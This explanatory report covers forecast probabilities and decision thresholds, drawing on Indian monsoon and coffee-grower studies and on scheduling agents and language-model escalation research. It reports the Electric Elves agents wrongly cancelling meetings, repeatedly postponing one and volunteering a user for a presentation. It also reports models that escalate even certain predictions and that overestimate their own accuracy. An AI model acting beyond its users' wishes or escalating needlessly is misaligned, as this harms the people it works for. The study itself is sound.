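Aitken and colleagues start from the problem that the forecaster knows more about the weather but less about the farm than the farmer does. Suppose that rain has begun in early June, with a 30% chance that it is a false onset, and two neighbouring farmers are deciding whether to plant. Waiting would cost each of them $40 of harvest. If they planted and the onset proved false, the farmer without irrigation would lose the seedlings, worth $200. The other has a well that would keep most of the seedlings alive through the dry spell, and would lose $80.

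| | No well | Well |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of waiting, C | $40 | $40 |
| Loss from planting in a false onset, L | $200 | $80 |
| Action threshold, C/L | 20% | 50% |
| Average loss from planting now at a 30% risk | $60 | $24 |
| Better choice | Wait | Plant |

The farmer with the well loses $16 on average if the forecaster tells everyone to wait, and the farmer without one loses $20 if the forecaster tells everyone to plant. As with the frost warnings, no single cut-off suits both, but each can choose correctly if the forecaster gives them the probability.

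Two farmers who would lose the same amount of money may also choose differently if one has savings or wages to fall back on. Aitken and colleagues contrast a farmer who would lose their livelihood if the crop failed, and who may find a 30% risk too high, with one who has a secure income outside farming. Like an orchard owner who fears a ruinous year, the first farmer will take the precaution at a lower probability than the C/L rule gives.

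More accurate information about the farms would help the forecaster here, but more confidence in the 30% would not. If half the farmers in a district have wells, an AI system that gave every farmer the same instruction would have only a 50% chance of being right about any one of them, however well it understood the weather. Deferring adds very little work, since the message has to go out anyway and the farmer is already thinking about when to plant. Because asking takes so little, c is close to zero, and the confidence threshold of 1 − c/L is close to 100%.

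The general argument rests on a theorem about comparing sources of information, which the statistician David Blackwell published in 1953. If someone who has one source can always reproduce a second by throwing away detail or adding random noise, then the first is at least as useful as the second for every decision. The converse also holds. If one source is at least as useful as another for every decision, then the other can be reproduced from it in this way.

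A yes-or-no forecast contains less information than a probability, because anyone who knows the probability and the cut-off can work out the yes or no. Aitken and colleagues' first proposition is that every farmer does at least as well on average with the probabilities. For each probability that the forecaster might send, the farmer picks the action with the best average result at that probability. An action chosen from the yes-or-no forecast may be the same one, but it cannot have a better average result. Since this is true for each probability, it is also true on average over all the forecasts in a season. The argument assumes that the forecast is calibrated.

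The phrase "at least as well" covers farmers who gain nothing. If the forecaster's cut-off happens to match a farmer's threshold, the yes or no is all that farmer needs. The proposition also assumes that people understand the number. A farmer who reads "30% chance" as "probably not" has in effect received the yes-or-no forecast. Aitken and colleagues note that understanding varies with wording and context, and the designers of the 2025 messages held focus groups with farmers to find wording that worked.

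### A forecast has to beat what farmers know

A calibrated forecast is enough to protect someone who sees only the forecast, but farmers can also see whether it has rained. Aitken and colleagues give an example from an area that includes part of Telangana. In the historical record, the monsoon starts there in the week after 26 June in about 9% of years. But if it has not started by 26 June, the chance that it will start in the next week is 42%. This is because the monsoon starts after 26 June in only about 21% of years, and those years include the 9%, so the chance is 9% divided by about 21%.

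A farmer whose field is still dry on 26 June knows that the rains are late and has good reason to expect them soon. The chance of their arriving is 9% based on the fixed historical record, but a sensible estimate that accounts for the delay is 42%. If an AI model gives 20%, the rains seem near compared with the 9% figure. But a farmer who replaces the 42% estimate with the model's forecast may put off preparing the field, and will be worse off unless the model has detected something in the atmosphere that justifies the lower figure. Developers who compare a forecast only with the fixed historical record will therefore overstate its value, and may send out forecasts that are worse than farmers' own estimates.

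Some farmers will combine a forecast correctly with their own knowledge, and they cannot lose by receiving it. Others will take the number at face value, perhaps because they assume that the forecaster has already allowed for the obvious. Under the second proposition, no farmer of either kind is worse off on average for receiving a forecast that is calibrated and already includes what farmers think the forecaster knows. A farmer gains only if the forecast also contains new information that bears on a decision the farmer faces.

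Aitken and colleagues turned the condition into a rule: no forecast should go out unless it beats a baseline built from historical onset dates and updated each week that the rains don't arrive. The baseline accounts for public knowledge, such as whether the rains have started, but not for what a farmer knows about one low-lying field. The orchard owners who adjusted the frost forecast for their own trees had to make that sort of correction themselves.

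### Changed decisions as a measure of value

According to the third proposition, a trial in a single season cannot show how good a forecast is by comparing the incomes of farmers who did and didn't receive it, however many farmers take part. Suppose a forecast gives an 80% chance of a regional flood, and half the farmers receive it and take precautions. If no flood comes, the trial records the cost of the precautions and none of the benefit. Adding another 10,000 farmers would measure that cost more precisely, but it would not measure the benefit in years when the flood does come.

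Income can be a misleading measure even when averaged over many years. Aitken and colleagues show this with the example of a farmer who faces a 10% risk of drought and can buy insurance. The farmer's satisfaction is the square root of income, so going from nothing to 16 raises it four times as much as going from 81 to 100. A forecast sorts the years into 80% with no risk of drought and 20% with a 50% risk.

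| Policy | Income, no drought | Income, drought | Average income | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never insure | 100 | 0 | 90 | 9.0 |
| Always insure | 81 | 16 | 74.5 | 8.5 |
| Insure only after a warning | 100, or 81 after a warning | 16 | 89.7 | 9.3 |

With the forecast, the farmer insures only in the risky years and is better off, but earns slightly less on average. An evaluator who measured only income would conclude that the forecast had harmed the farmer.

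Aitken and colleagues propose counting changed decisions instead. A farmer who understands a sound forecast and then does something different must expect the new choice to be better. Under their fifth proposition, the number of farmers who benefit from a forecasting service over time is at least the number expected to change their decisions because of one season's forecast. Decisions are also easier to measure than profits, because a forecast affects profit only through what the farmer does, and floods, pests and prices then add noise. In the Telangana trial, researchers found clear changes in planting but could not determine the effect on profits. Evaluators have to look for changes in both directions, because these can offset each other, and the average in Telangana hardly changed.

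The weakness of this measure is that a bad forecast can change decisions too. If the Potsdam forecast had been wrong by a month, the pessimists might have planted just as much cotton. The proposition excludes such cases by assuming that the forecast is calibrated, includes what farmers already know and reaches people who understand it. An evaluator has to establish separately that these assumptions hold before counting a changed decision as a benefit. Even then, the number of changed decisions does not measure the size of the benefit.

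### The 2025 forecasts

India's Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers' Welfare put these ideas into practice in 13 states, issuing new probabilities each week. The forecasts drew on two AI weather models. Google's NeuralGCM combines equations of atmospheric physics with neural networks, and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' AIFS is trained entirely on past weather data.

Neither was fit to send out unaltered. NeuralGCM's raw probabilities were overconfident, or more extreme than its record justified, and they scored worse than the weekly updated baseline, which contains no weather forecast. Recalibration improved them greatly. But on some measures even the recalibrated model failed to beat the baseline more than a week or two ahead, so a farmer who took those longer-range forecasts at face value could have done better with the baseline.

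The strict definition of onset makes forecasting harder. To predict that the monsoon will start in 15 days, a model must also predict no long dry spell in the following 30, and AI models cannot skillfully predict rainfall 45 days ahead. Aitken and colleagues therefore blended the models with the baseline. For each of the next four weeks, they took the baseline's probability of onset and each AI model's predictions of the wettest five days and the driest ten. They then fitted a regression to past seasons to determine how much weight to give each. A predicted wet spell counts for more in late June, when it probably marks the real onset, than in early June, when a dry spell often follows. Because the regression is fitted to what happened in those seasons, it also corrects the overconfidence.

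The blend was well calibrated when tested on each year from 2000 to 2024 after being fitted to the other years. One week ahead, its Brier score was about 15% better than the updated baseline's, and it kept a smaller advantage out to four weeks. It also beat every fixed weighted average of the same forecasts, including one with weights chosen in hindsight. These results could overstate the blend's skill, because the AI models were trained on weather from most of those years. In an older test period, 1965 to 1978, the advantage was smaller and lasted three weeks.

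The 2025 season was a cleaner test because the team published each forecast as it was made. The monsoon reached the mainland on 24 May, eight days early, then stalled for more than two weeks from 29 May. The blend predicted the dry period, and its Brier score was about 20% better than that of the fixed historical record. Part of that margin arose because the historical record was an unusually poor guide in an atypical year, while the blend was about as accurate as in a normal one.

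Delivery was less successful. The monsoon had already passed the southernmost areas when the programme began. In seven of the forecast grid squares, the rains had started by the agricultural definition before any message went out, and in five others a message went out one to three days late. Each square was about 200 km across, and onset can vary a good deal within that distance. The accuracy figures show that most of the probabilities were useful, but they don't measure how many of the 38 million farmers read them or planted differently as a result.

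The government and outside funders have since expanded this work. The meteorological department launched its own AI monsoon model in May 2026 (Mukherjee, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*, 2026). In September, the OpenAI Foundation announced $60 million to bring AI forecasts to 100 million small farmers over three years (*AI forecasting for smallholder farmers*, 2026). The recipients include the University of Chicago and the University of California, Berkeley, where many of Aitken's co-authors work.

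### If the forecaster could learn the stakes

The case for leaving the choice to farmers depends on the forecaster not knowing their losses. Better rain forecasts would not reveal those losses, but a phone service could ask farmers whether they have a well, or at what risk of a false onset they would rather wait, much as the trial's surveyors found out what each farmer would pay. If one neighbour's threshold was 20% and the other's 50%, the service could turn the 30% forecast into "wait" for the first and "plant" for the second, and neither would lose anything by following the advice. Aitken and colleagues' argument still applies if the forecaster knows farmers' losses but has to send everyone the same message.

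The answers would not have to be exact because a mistake, like an error in the frost probabilities, matters only within a limited range. If the phone service records a threshold of 50% instead of 20% for the farmer without a well, its advice is wrong only when the risk is between those two figures. For the same reason, the forecaster does not always need to ask. If every farmer's threshold lies between 20% and 50%, a single instruction suits them all when the risk is 5%, and the farmers need to choose for themselves only when the forecast falls inside that range.

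Thresholds also change during the season. A false onset does more harm to a farmer who has borrowed money for seed in May, and less to one whose son has found work in Hyderabad. An answer the service collected in April may be out of date when the first rain falls in June.

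## How false alarms change coffee growers' use of forecasts

The forecast in the Telangana trial was correct, so the trial could not show how farmers respond to a wrong one. Coffee growers in the neighbouring state of Karnataka have to deal with wrong forecasts. They irrigate or wait for showers before the spring blossom, time their fertiliser to avoid heavy rain and need dry weather after the harvest to dry the beans. In *Weathering Climate Change*, Surendra, Cole and Harigaya (2025) studied how they react to these errors, first in paid games with 1,212 growers and then in a phone service for more than 27,000.

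### The games and the bids

In one game, farmers advised an imaginary trader on where to set up a stall. A farmer advising a tea seller, who does best in the rain, might see a 60% chance of rain in one village and a 90% chance in another. The farmer chose a village and staked one to five points, each worth a rupee, on the choice. The researchers then drew the weather at random using the stated probability, so the forecasts were perfectly calibrated and a failure in one round gave no information about the next.

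Farmers reacted to failed forecasts even though the game told those who had chosen well and been unlucky that their advice was good. After a correct forecast, farmers chose the better village 87.5% of the time and staked 4.2 points on average. After a failed one, they chose the better village about three percentage points less often and staked 0.2 to 0.3 points less.

The farmers then bid for eight months of real forecasts under the same random-price rules as in Telangana, which gave them no reason to bid less than the service was worth to them. Bids averaged 25.55 rupees ($0.30) a month, about three times the 8 rupees it would cost to serve each farmer if 50,000 used the service. But farmers who had seen a false alarm in the games bid about 10% less than those who hadn't, even though the games had not used the real service.

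### What happened after real false alarms

From April 2024, the Coffee Board of India and the development organisation Precision Development (PxD) phoned farmers every five days with a rainfall forecast for the next five days. A typical message gave a 70% chance of rain and an expected rainfall of one inch. In some randomly chosen villages, farmers heard only the expected amount. In the main analysis, a false alarm is a forecast that put the chance of rain above 50% when no rain fell.

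Surendra and colleagues could not deliberately send farmers wrong forecasts, but some forecasts were wrong by chance, and nobody could know in advance which ones would be. The researchers therefore compared how often farmers answered the next call after a false alarm and after a correct forecast, adjusting for place, week and rainfall.

Farmers answered 60.6% of calls after a correct forecast. After a false alarm, the rate was 9.2 percentage points lower, a 15% drop. PxD's *Lab-in-the-field and Weather Forecast Service Experiment with Coffee Farmers* reports a smaller drop of 4.5 points, or about 7%, from comparing each farmer only with the same farmer at other times. The two estimates should be closer if the forecast errors were purely a matter of chance. They may differ because discouragement lasts, which would also lower a farmer's answering rate in the comparison periods. The data are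 also thinner than the 343,000 calls suggest, because everyone in an 18 km square received the same forecast and there were only 21 squares.

Older records from the growers' advice line count against another explanation, that farmers lose interest in rain forecasts when the weather is dry. Farmers made 29% more calls to the line after unusually dry weeks in the monsoon. In a phone survey of about 500 users, the share who had recently relied on the service for a decision was 54% after a correct forecast and 14.5 percentage points lower after a false alarm.

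A later false alarm discouraged farmers less if their early forecasts had been accurate. It reduced the answer rate by 12.9 percentage points among farmers who had received a wrong forecast in their first five calls, but by only 8.3 points among those whose first five forecasts were all correct, a 36% smaller drop.

Some growers also reacted more strongly than others. The first two rows of the table cover only the farmers who had played the games.

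| Stronger reaction | Drop in calls answered, points | Weaker reaction | Drop in calls answered, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 12.4 | Less risk-averse | 9.4 |
| Grow Arabica, which is more sensitive to weather | 12.5 | Do not grow Arabica | 7.2 |
| No working irrigation | 10.2 | Working irrigation | 8.6 |
| Area with steadier rainfall | 11.1 | Area with more variable rainfall | 6.2 |

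The first three rows are worrying, because the growers most exposed to bad weather have the most to gain from a good forecast. High stakes are a good reason to act at a different probability, but they do not make one failed forecast stronger evidence that the service is bad. Growers in areas with variable rain were more forgiving, perhaps because they already knew how hard rain is to predict.

### Was it a misunderstanding of probability?

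These reactions are hard to explain with the simple cost-loss model, in which users take calibrated probabilities at face value. When calibrated forecasts give a 70% chance of rain, it should stay dry about three times in ten, so one dry spell after such a forecast is no reason to stop using them.

Misunderstanding the percentages does not seem to explain the farmers' reaction to false alarms. Those who heard a probability reacted about as strongly (a drop of 9.8 points) as those who heard only an amount of rain (8.3 points). Training in probability did not help much either. Before the games, some farmers watched a video about climate change, and others watched the same video with a lesson on probability added. The lesson raised the share who passed a test on probability by about six points, from roughly 40%, though the evidence for that gain is weak. It had no clear effect on how well they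 interpreted forecasts, their scores in the games or how often they later answered the phone.

PxD also made six extra calls to farmers in some villages to explain that an 80% chance of rain means rain eight times in ten. These calls reduced the effect of wrong forecasts on whether farmers answered forecast calls by about 7%. However, farmers who got the extra calls answered about three percentage points fewer forecast calls, probably because they were tired of being called. By the study's estimates, the extra calls did more harm than good whatever share of the forecasts had been wrong.

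Explaining why a particular forecast failed might work better than PxD's extra calls, which explained forecasts in general. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, advises warning agencies that people usually keep responding if they understand why a false alarm happened. The next forecast could include a sentence explaining the last failure, without another call, but the Karnataka study did not test this.

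### When the reaction is reasonable

A new user does not know whether a service's probabilities are calibrated and has to learn from the results. Suppose a grower thinks a new service is equally likely to be good or worthless. When the service forecasts a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time if the service is good, but only 40% of the time, the base rate, if it is worthless. The chance of a false alarm is therefore 30% with a good service and 60% with a worthless one, so one false alarm should lower the grower's confidence that the service is good from 50% to 33%.

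A grower who has heard 20 of these forecasts and seen rain after 14 should be about 98% confident that the service is good. One more false alarm should lower that only to about 95%. A large reaction to a false alarm is therefore reasonable only before the service has built a long, good record. The growers also had grounds for suspicion. Only about a third of those in the games trusted the forecasts they already had. The researchers had also told them before they bid that the new forecasts correctly predicted rain 92% or 96% of the time, depending on the district. Anyone who expected that success rate from every forecast had reason to be surprised by a failure.

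The reaction in the games is harder to defend because the probabilities there were exact. Farmers may have been judging each forecast as right or wrong. In Surendra and colleagues' model, trust is a number between 0 and 1 that rises after a correct forecast and falls after a wrong one, in smaller steps as experience builds up. This explains why early forecasts matter, but a farmer who learned this way would never fully trust a calibrated 70% forecast. Trust would eventually settle at about 0.7 because the forecast fails three times in ten.

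The model then uses trust to weight the forecast against the farmer's prior belief. If a farmer with a trust of 0.7 and a prior belief of 40% hears a 70% forecast of rain, the farmer's new estimate is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 40% = 61%. If the farmer's action threshold is 65%, the farmer will wrongly fail to act, and more experience will not fix the mistake.

Anthony Millner had put users' perceptions and learning into the cost-loss model some years earlier. His 2008 paper, *Getting the Most out of Ensemble Forecasts*, shows that users usually have to believe a forecast is very accurate before they see any value in it. In his 2009 paper, *What is the true value of forecasts?*, users learn by trial and error, following the psychological theory of reinforcement: they repeat choices that have worked and drop those that have not. These users fall furthest short of ideal users when the forecast is moderately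 good. That makes sense, because an excellent forecast is seldom wrong and a very poor one has little value to lose.

### What a false alarm adds to the threshold

If a false alarm makes people less likely to heed later warnings, it does more harm than the wasted precaution alone. Suppose a service can warn a grower to cover coffee beans that are drying outdoors. Covering them costs 10 and rain on uncovered beans costs 100, so a warning is ordinarily worthwhile when the chance of rain exceeds 10%. Suppose a false alarm also makes the grower five percentage points less likely to heed each of the next five warnings, and heeding a warning saves 40 on average. The false alarm then causes an additional expected loss of 5 × 0.05 × 40 = 10.

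Write A for the cost of lost attention. If the grower heeds today's warning, sending it costs C for the covering, plus A if no rain comes, which has probability 1 − p. Sending nothing costs pL on average. The warning is worth sending when pL is greater than C + (1 − p)A, which rearranges to

p > (C + A)/(L + A).

| Cost of lost attention, A | Probability at which a warning is worth sending |
|---|---|
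| 0 | 10% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 30 | 31% |

With A at 10, the service should stay silent at a 15% chance of rain, even though a grower who already knew that figure should cover the beans. Misses can also reduce attention. In Karnataka, the share of calls that farmers answered was 3.4 percentage points lower after rain that the service had not forecast. If a miss has that effect on each of the next five warnings here, it adds another 6.8 to the loss, which lowers the warning threshold only from 18% to 17%.

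The example treats A as fixed, but people's attention depends on all the warnings a service sends. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, allow for this by assuming that people obey a larger share of warnings when the service sets a higher threshold. In one of their cases, C/L is 1% and people are only mildly intolerant of false alarms. They would obey about 40% of warnings sent at a 1% threshold and 79% of those sent at 30%. The best threshold is about 30%, and using it instead of 1% cuts the average expense by more than half. The benefit nearly disappears if the event is rare and people are very intolerant, because they then respond only to near-certain warnings, which the service can rarely give.

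Roulston and Smith add that forecasters who publish only probabilities do not need to adjust for this, since users make their own decisions. The Karnataka results suggest a limit to that advice, because farmers who received probabilities also stopped answering the calls. A phone call takes up attention whatever its message. A service can still give an honest 15% to anyone who looks up the forecast, and call farmers only when the probability is higher. An AI system that asks for approval has the same problem if people start approving its repeated requests without reading them.

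*Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* compares two European weather models on several costs, including a penalty for the trust lost through repeated false alarms. In some southern European cities, the physics-based model, which catches more events, is better when protection is cheap. The AI model, which is better at avoiding false alarms, is preferable when protection costs more.

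One service's false alarms may also damage trust in others. Aitken, Tippett and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* that bad forecasts can reduce later demand even for better ones. The Karnataka survey offers some support for this, since the share of farmers who trusted the forecasts they used, from any source, was 16 percentage points lower after forecasts that overstated the amount of rain. A provider that counts only its own lost listeners will therefore set A too low.

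Because early errors do more damage, a new service may want to start with a higher warning threshold and lower it as users gain experience. In the coffee example, it might lower the threshold from 31% to 18%. The higher threshold would cost growers money at first. At a 25% chance of rain, an unwarned grower loses 25 on average, when covering the beans would have cost 10.

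## When a scheduling assistant should act, ask or do nothing

An unwanted offer of help is also a kind of false alarm. LookOut, a Microsoft Research prototype from the late 1990s, chose whether to set up an appointment, ask if the user wanted one, or do nothing for each email the user opened, in order to limit such interruptions. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) bases this choice on the expected value of each option. The Electric Elves, a team of agents that rescheduled meetings for a research group in 2000, had the further problem that the person they asked might be slow to answer while other people waited.

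### LookOut's two thresholds

LookOut worked alongside Microsoft's Outlook email and calendar program. When the user opened a message, a text classifier estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something or look at the calendar. If LookOut acted, it searched the text for a date and time, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct and save.

Horvitz gives equations but no numerical values, so the values below are made up. They measure how much better or worse off the user is than if LookOut does nothing.

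| | User wants an appointment | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | +10 | −10 |
| Ask first | +7 | −1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

A question takes up some of the user's time, so asking is worth less than acting when the user wants an appointment. It does far less harm when the user doesn't. If p is the probability that the user wants one, the average values are:

- Act: 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10
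- Ask: 7p − (1 − p) = 8p − 1
- Do nothing: 0

Asking is better than doing nothing when 8p − 1 > 0, or p > 12.5%. Acting is better than asking when 20p − 10 > 8p − 1, or p > 75%. LookOut should therefore do nothing below 12.5%, ask between 12.5% and 75%, and act above 75%. Without the option to ask, it should act above 50%. Asking has its largest advantage at exactly 50%, where it is worth 3 on average and both acting and doing nothing are worth 0.

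The thresholds change with the user's circumstances. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else. If the harm rises from 10 to 20 for an unwanted appointment and from 1 to 3 for an unwanted question, asking is best at probabilities between 30% and 85%. Users could give LookOut their own values or set the two thresholds directly.

The rule also needs calibrated probabilities. Horvitz's team first trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. If only 10% of the messages in a real inbox are relevant, and no one corrects for the difference, a message that the classifier rates at 50% has about a 10% chance of being relevant. LookOut would then ask when it should do nothing. It kept learning from each user's behaviour, which may have reduced this error, but Horvitz reports no test of its probabilities.

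If the user ignored a question, LookOut withdrew it after a while. Little was lost, because nobody else was waiting for the answer.

### The Electric Elves' first mistakes

Each member of a research group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute had an agent named Friday. The Fridays ordered lunch, volunteered their users for presentations and told one another when a user would be late. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) says the hardest decision was whether a user would get to a meeting on time. The user usually knew, but might not answer the agent's question, leaving colleagues waiting in the meeting room.

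The first version learned two decision trees, which are branching sets of simple tests, from records of earlier decisions. One tree chose an action and the other determined whether Friday should ask before taking it. When the second tree called for asking, Friday waited indefinitely, and colleagues wasted their time waiting for news that never came. The researchers then added a limit of five minutes, after which Friday acted on its own. Several serious mistakes followed:

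- Tambe's Friday wrongly cancelled a meeting with the division director.
- Pynadath's Friday ran out of time waiting for an answer and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting.
- One Friday postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he did not want to give.

A learned yes-or-no rule for handing over control does not directly account for how much harm a mistake would do. Friday had generalised too far from a few examples, and nothing made it more cautious about cancelling a director's meeting than about taking a less serious step. The time limit returned decisions to Friday that the second tree had assigned to the user, and Friday's guess was no better after the user failed to reply. The 50 postponements happened because the rule did not add up the nuisance to everyone else, although each postponement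 was reasonable by itself. Scerri and colleagues accept that the trees might eventually have learned all this, but only from a very large number of examples.

### Asking, waiting and buying time

Suppose that in the LookOut example, colleagues have to wait while the agent asks its question, whatever the answer is. Both values for asking then fall by the expected loss from the wait.

| Expected cost of waiting | Range of p in which asking is best |
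|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% to 75% |
| 1 | 25% to 67% |
| 2 | 37.5% to 58% |
| 3 | None (the two thresholds meet at 50%) |

If waiting for an answer lowers the payoff of asking by 3, asking loses even its largest advantage over acting or doing nothing. The agent should then act when its forecast probability is above 50% and do nothing when it is below 50%, as it would if it could not ask.

Friday's users took five minutes on average to answer a question on their workstation and an hour on a handheld device. If each minute of waiting lowers utility by 0.2, the average wait lowers it by 1 at the workstation and by 12 on the handheld. So a question may be worth asking only when the user is at a workstation.

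An agent can also ask the user first and decide for itself later if no reply comes. Suppose the user's answer is worth 6 more than Friday's own guess, and a user at a workstation has a 20% chance of replying in any given minute. Waiting one more minute gains 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 on average. If every minute of delay loses 1, Friday should keep waiting until the user replies. If the loss per minute keeps rising, as it does when people are sitting in a meeting room, Friday should act once the next minute would lose more than 1.2. Scerri and colleagues prove a general version of this rule.

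Friday could also announce a 15-minute delay to give the user more time to reply. A delay inconveniences people, but they can carry on with other work instead of waiting in the room. If announcing the delay does 1 unit of harm and avoids a wait that would have done 3, asking is again the best choice between 25% and 67%. A delay helps most when the chance of a reply is neither very high nor very low, because the extra time is useful only if the user will reply but not right away.

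The revised Friday planned whole sequences of these steps with a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the chances of what happens next and the reward or penalty for each step. Friday's model had 2,800 situations for each meeting, and a standard algorithm found the best action in each. In one plan, Friday asked the user, waited, and then delayed the meeting by 15 minutes if no answer came. Because the penalties for repeated changes added up, Friday tended to choose one long delay over many short ones, and it could not postpone a meeting a fourth time. Users could add their own constraints, and some stopped their agents from moving meetings to lunchtime.

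Scerri and colleagues used a simpler model to estimate the value of several plans, where higher is better.

| Meeting and user's location | Act at once | Ask, then act | Ask, delay, then act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in office | 14.8 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from department | 14.8 | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user in office | 14.6 | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large meeting, user away from department | 14.6 | 14.6 | 7.7 |

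The first version's policy of asking and then waiting indefinitely scored −277 for a small meeting with the user in the office, and far worse in the other cases. For a large meeting with the user away, asking had no benefit, because a reply was unlikely to come before the delay became too harmful.

### The revised system in use

Ten people used the Electric Elves between June and December 2000, and their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed or cancelled, and the agents usually handled at least half of the delayed meetings without the user's input. Scerri and colleagues report that the revised agents never repeated the serious mistakes of the first version. The remaining errors were typically small, such as asking a few minutes earlier than necessary.

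This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the two versions did not run side by side and the users included the system's designers. Some people also changed their behaviour, arriving a minute or two early in case Friday treated them as late and delayed the meeting. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008) reviews the project's lessons about privacy and social norms in offices, as well as about when agents should hand over control.

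Scerri and colleagues also varied the weights in the model. As they gave more weight to coworkers' time, Friday first asked in more situations and then in fewer. In the flood example, higher stakes made the agent less ready to act alone, but the downside of phoning the warehouse manager stayed the same. When higher stakes also make waiting more harmful, acting alone can become the better choice.

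### Clarifying questions in 2026

Assistants based on language models handle a wider range of requests than LookOut did, but some researchers still use its basic calculation. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a model list what the user might want, assign a probability to each possibility and predict the possible answers to a question. The assistant asks the question only if the expected improvement in its final choice exceeds a set penalty for asking. In 18 of 20 conditions, this method did at least as well as the best of several simpler rules, which the researchers had tuned separately for each task and penalty.

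But the calculation is only as good as the model's estimates. In one guessing game with the highest penalty per question, the method scored −0.96, when asking nothing would have scored 0, so it must have overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues also use the same penalty for every question, so their method would not account for questions becoming more disruptive in a full meeting room.

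M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) depart further from LookOut in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They start from the same idea of a question's value, but they train a model to ask useful questions instead of calculating that value during the conversation. They reward the model for recovering details that a simulated user has left out of an image request. In a study with 76 people, the trained model produced closer matches to a target picture than the untrained one. Its users answered 2.8 questions per picture instead of 4.9 and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534, although each question was longer. Those users decided when to stop. In simulations where the trained model decided, it tended to stop too early.

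### Acting first and allowing corrections

An assistant can sometimes avoid asking a question by doing something the user can easily undo. LookOut's appointments were drafts, and when it could not identify a day and time, it opened the calendar at the most likely week. Horvitz recommends that a system do less, but do it correctly, when it is unsure.

In the LookOut example, suppose that dismissing an unwanted draft is worth −2 to the user instead of −10. Acting is then worth 10p − 2(1 − p) = 12p − 2, which is more than asking is worth when p is above 25%. The range in which asking is best shrinks from 12.5–75% to 12.5–25%. If dismissing an unwanted draft is no worse for the user than answering an unwanted question, asking is never the best choice.

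*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds this option into an assistant that compares asking with acting and being corrected. In tests on ambiguous questions with simulated users, the assistant asked fewer clarifying questions when users could correct a wrong answer, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell. The assistant looks only one exchange ahead, so it could not plan a sequence as long as Friday's.

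The simulated users in the main tests corrected any answer that missed their meaning, but real users may not notice a mistake. Suppose an unwanted draft does 2 units of harm if the user spots it and 40 if it stays in the calendar unnoticed. If users overlook one in five, the average harm is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 40 = 9.6, which removes almost all the benefit of using a draft. Other people may also act on a mistake before anyone corrects it. Tambe could have asked the division director to restore their meeting, but the director might already have filled the time.

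Some work becomes harder to undo as it goes on. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from AI agents' instructions and supplied it partway through the task. On one set of tasks that required software tools, when the goal was unclear, at least one of three attempts succeeded 40% of the time if the agents never received the missing information, 78% if they received it a tenth of the way through and 39% if they received it at 70%. Information about inputs, such as which data source to use, lost its value more gradually. An agent that starts work on a guess should therefore check the goal almost immediately, but can often leave a question about its data until later.

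## How well language models judge when to ask for help

LookOut's designer wrote a rule for when to ask, and users could change the numbers in it. Most assistants built on language models have no such rule. The model chooses case by case whether to act or ask, and the people who deploy it may not know how confident it has to be to act alone. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found a way to measure that confidence threshold.

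### The thresholds models already have

Researchers tested eight models from four families on real decisions people had made. The models had to predict whether a hotel guest would keep or cancel a booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether reviewers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher.

Each test had two turns. In the first, the language model read the case and made a prediction. In the second, it saw its prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person. The prompt usually included a hint from a simple statistical model, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The hint indicated how likely a prediction was to be right, so the researchers could see how often the language model escalated at each level of accuracy.

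Every model escalated less as the accuracy rose. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates and call the accuracy at which the line crosses 50% the model's implicit threshold.

| Family | Model and implicit threshold | Model and implicit threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen3.5-9B: 56% | Qwen3.5-397B: 81% |
| GPT | GPT-5-mini: 53% | GPT-5-nano: 91% |
| Llama | Llama 4 Maverick: 92% | Llama 3.3 70B: over 100% |
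| Mistral | Mistral Small 24B: 85% | Mixtral 8x7B: over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model escalates more than half the time even when its prediction is certain to be right. The line is a rough summary because some models' escalation rates did not fall steadily.

These prompts did not mention any losses, so none of the thresholds is wrong in itself. But 53% suits a user who loses about twice as much from a wrong action as from a question, and 91% suits one who loses about 11 times as much. A company that switched from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5-nano to save money would also make that change in threshold, probably without knowing it. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

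### What a model's choices reveal about its confidence

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the hint, so that the model had to rely on its own estimate of its accuracy. If a model escalates 30% of bookings without a hint, and also escalated 30% when the hint implied an accuracy of 85%, they infer that the model estimates its own accuracy at 85%. This assumes that the model applies the same rule with and without the hint.

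By this measure, models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type (66%). The average self-estimate ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B, while their actual average accuracy was between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's self-estimate averaged 80%, close to its true 78%, but it was as much as 38 points too low on some loans and 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments.

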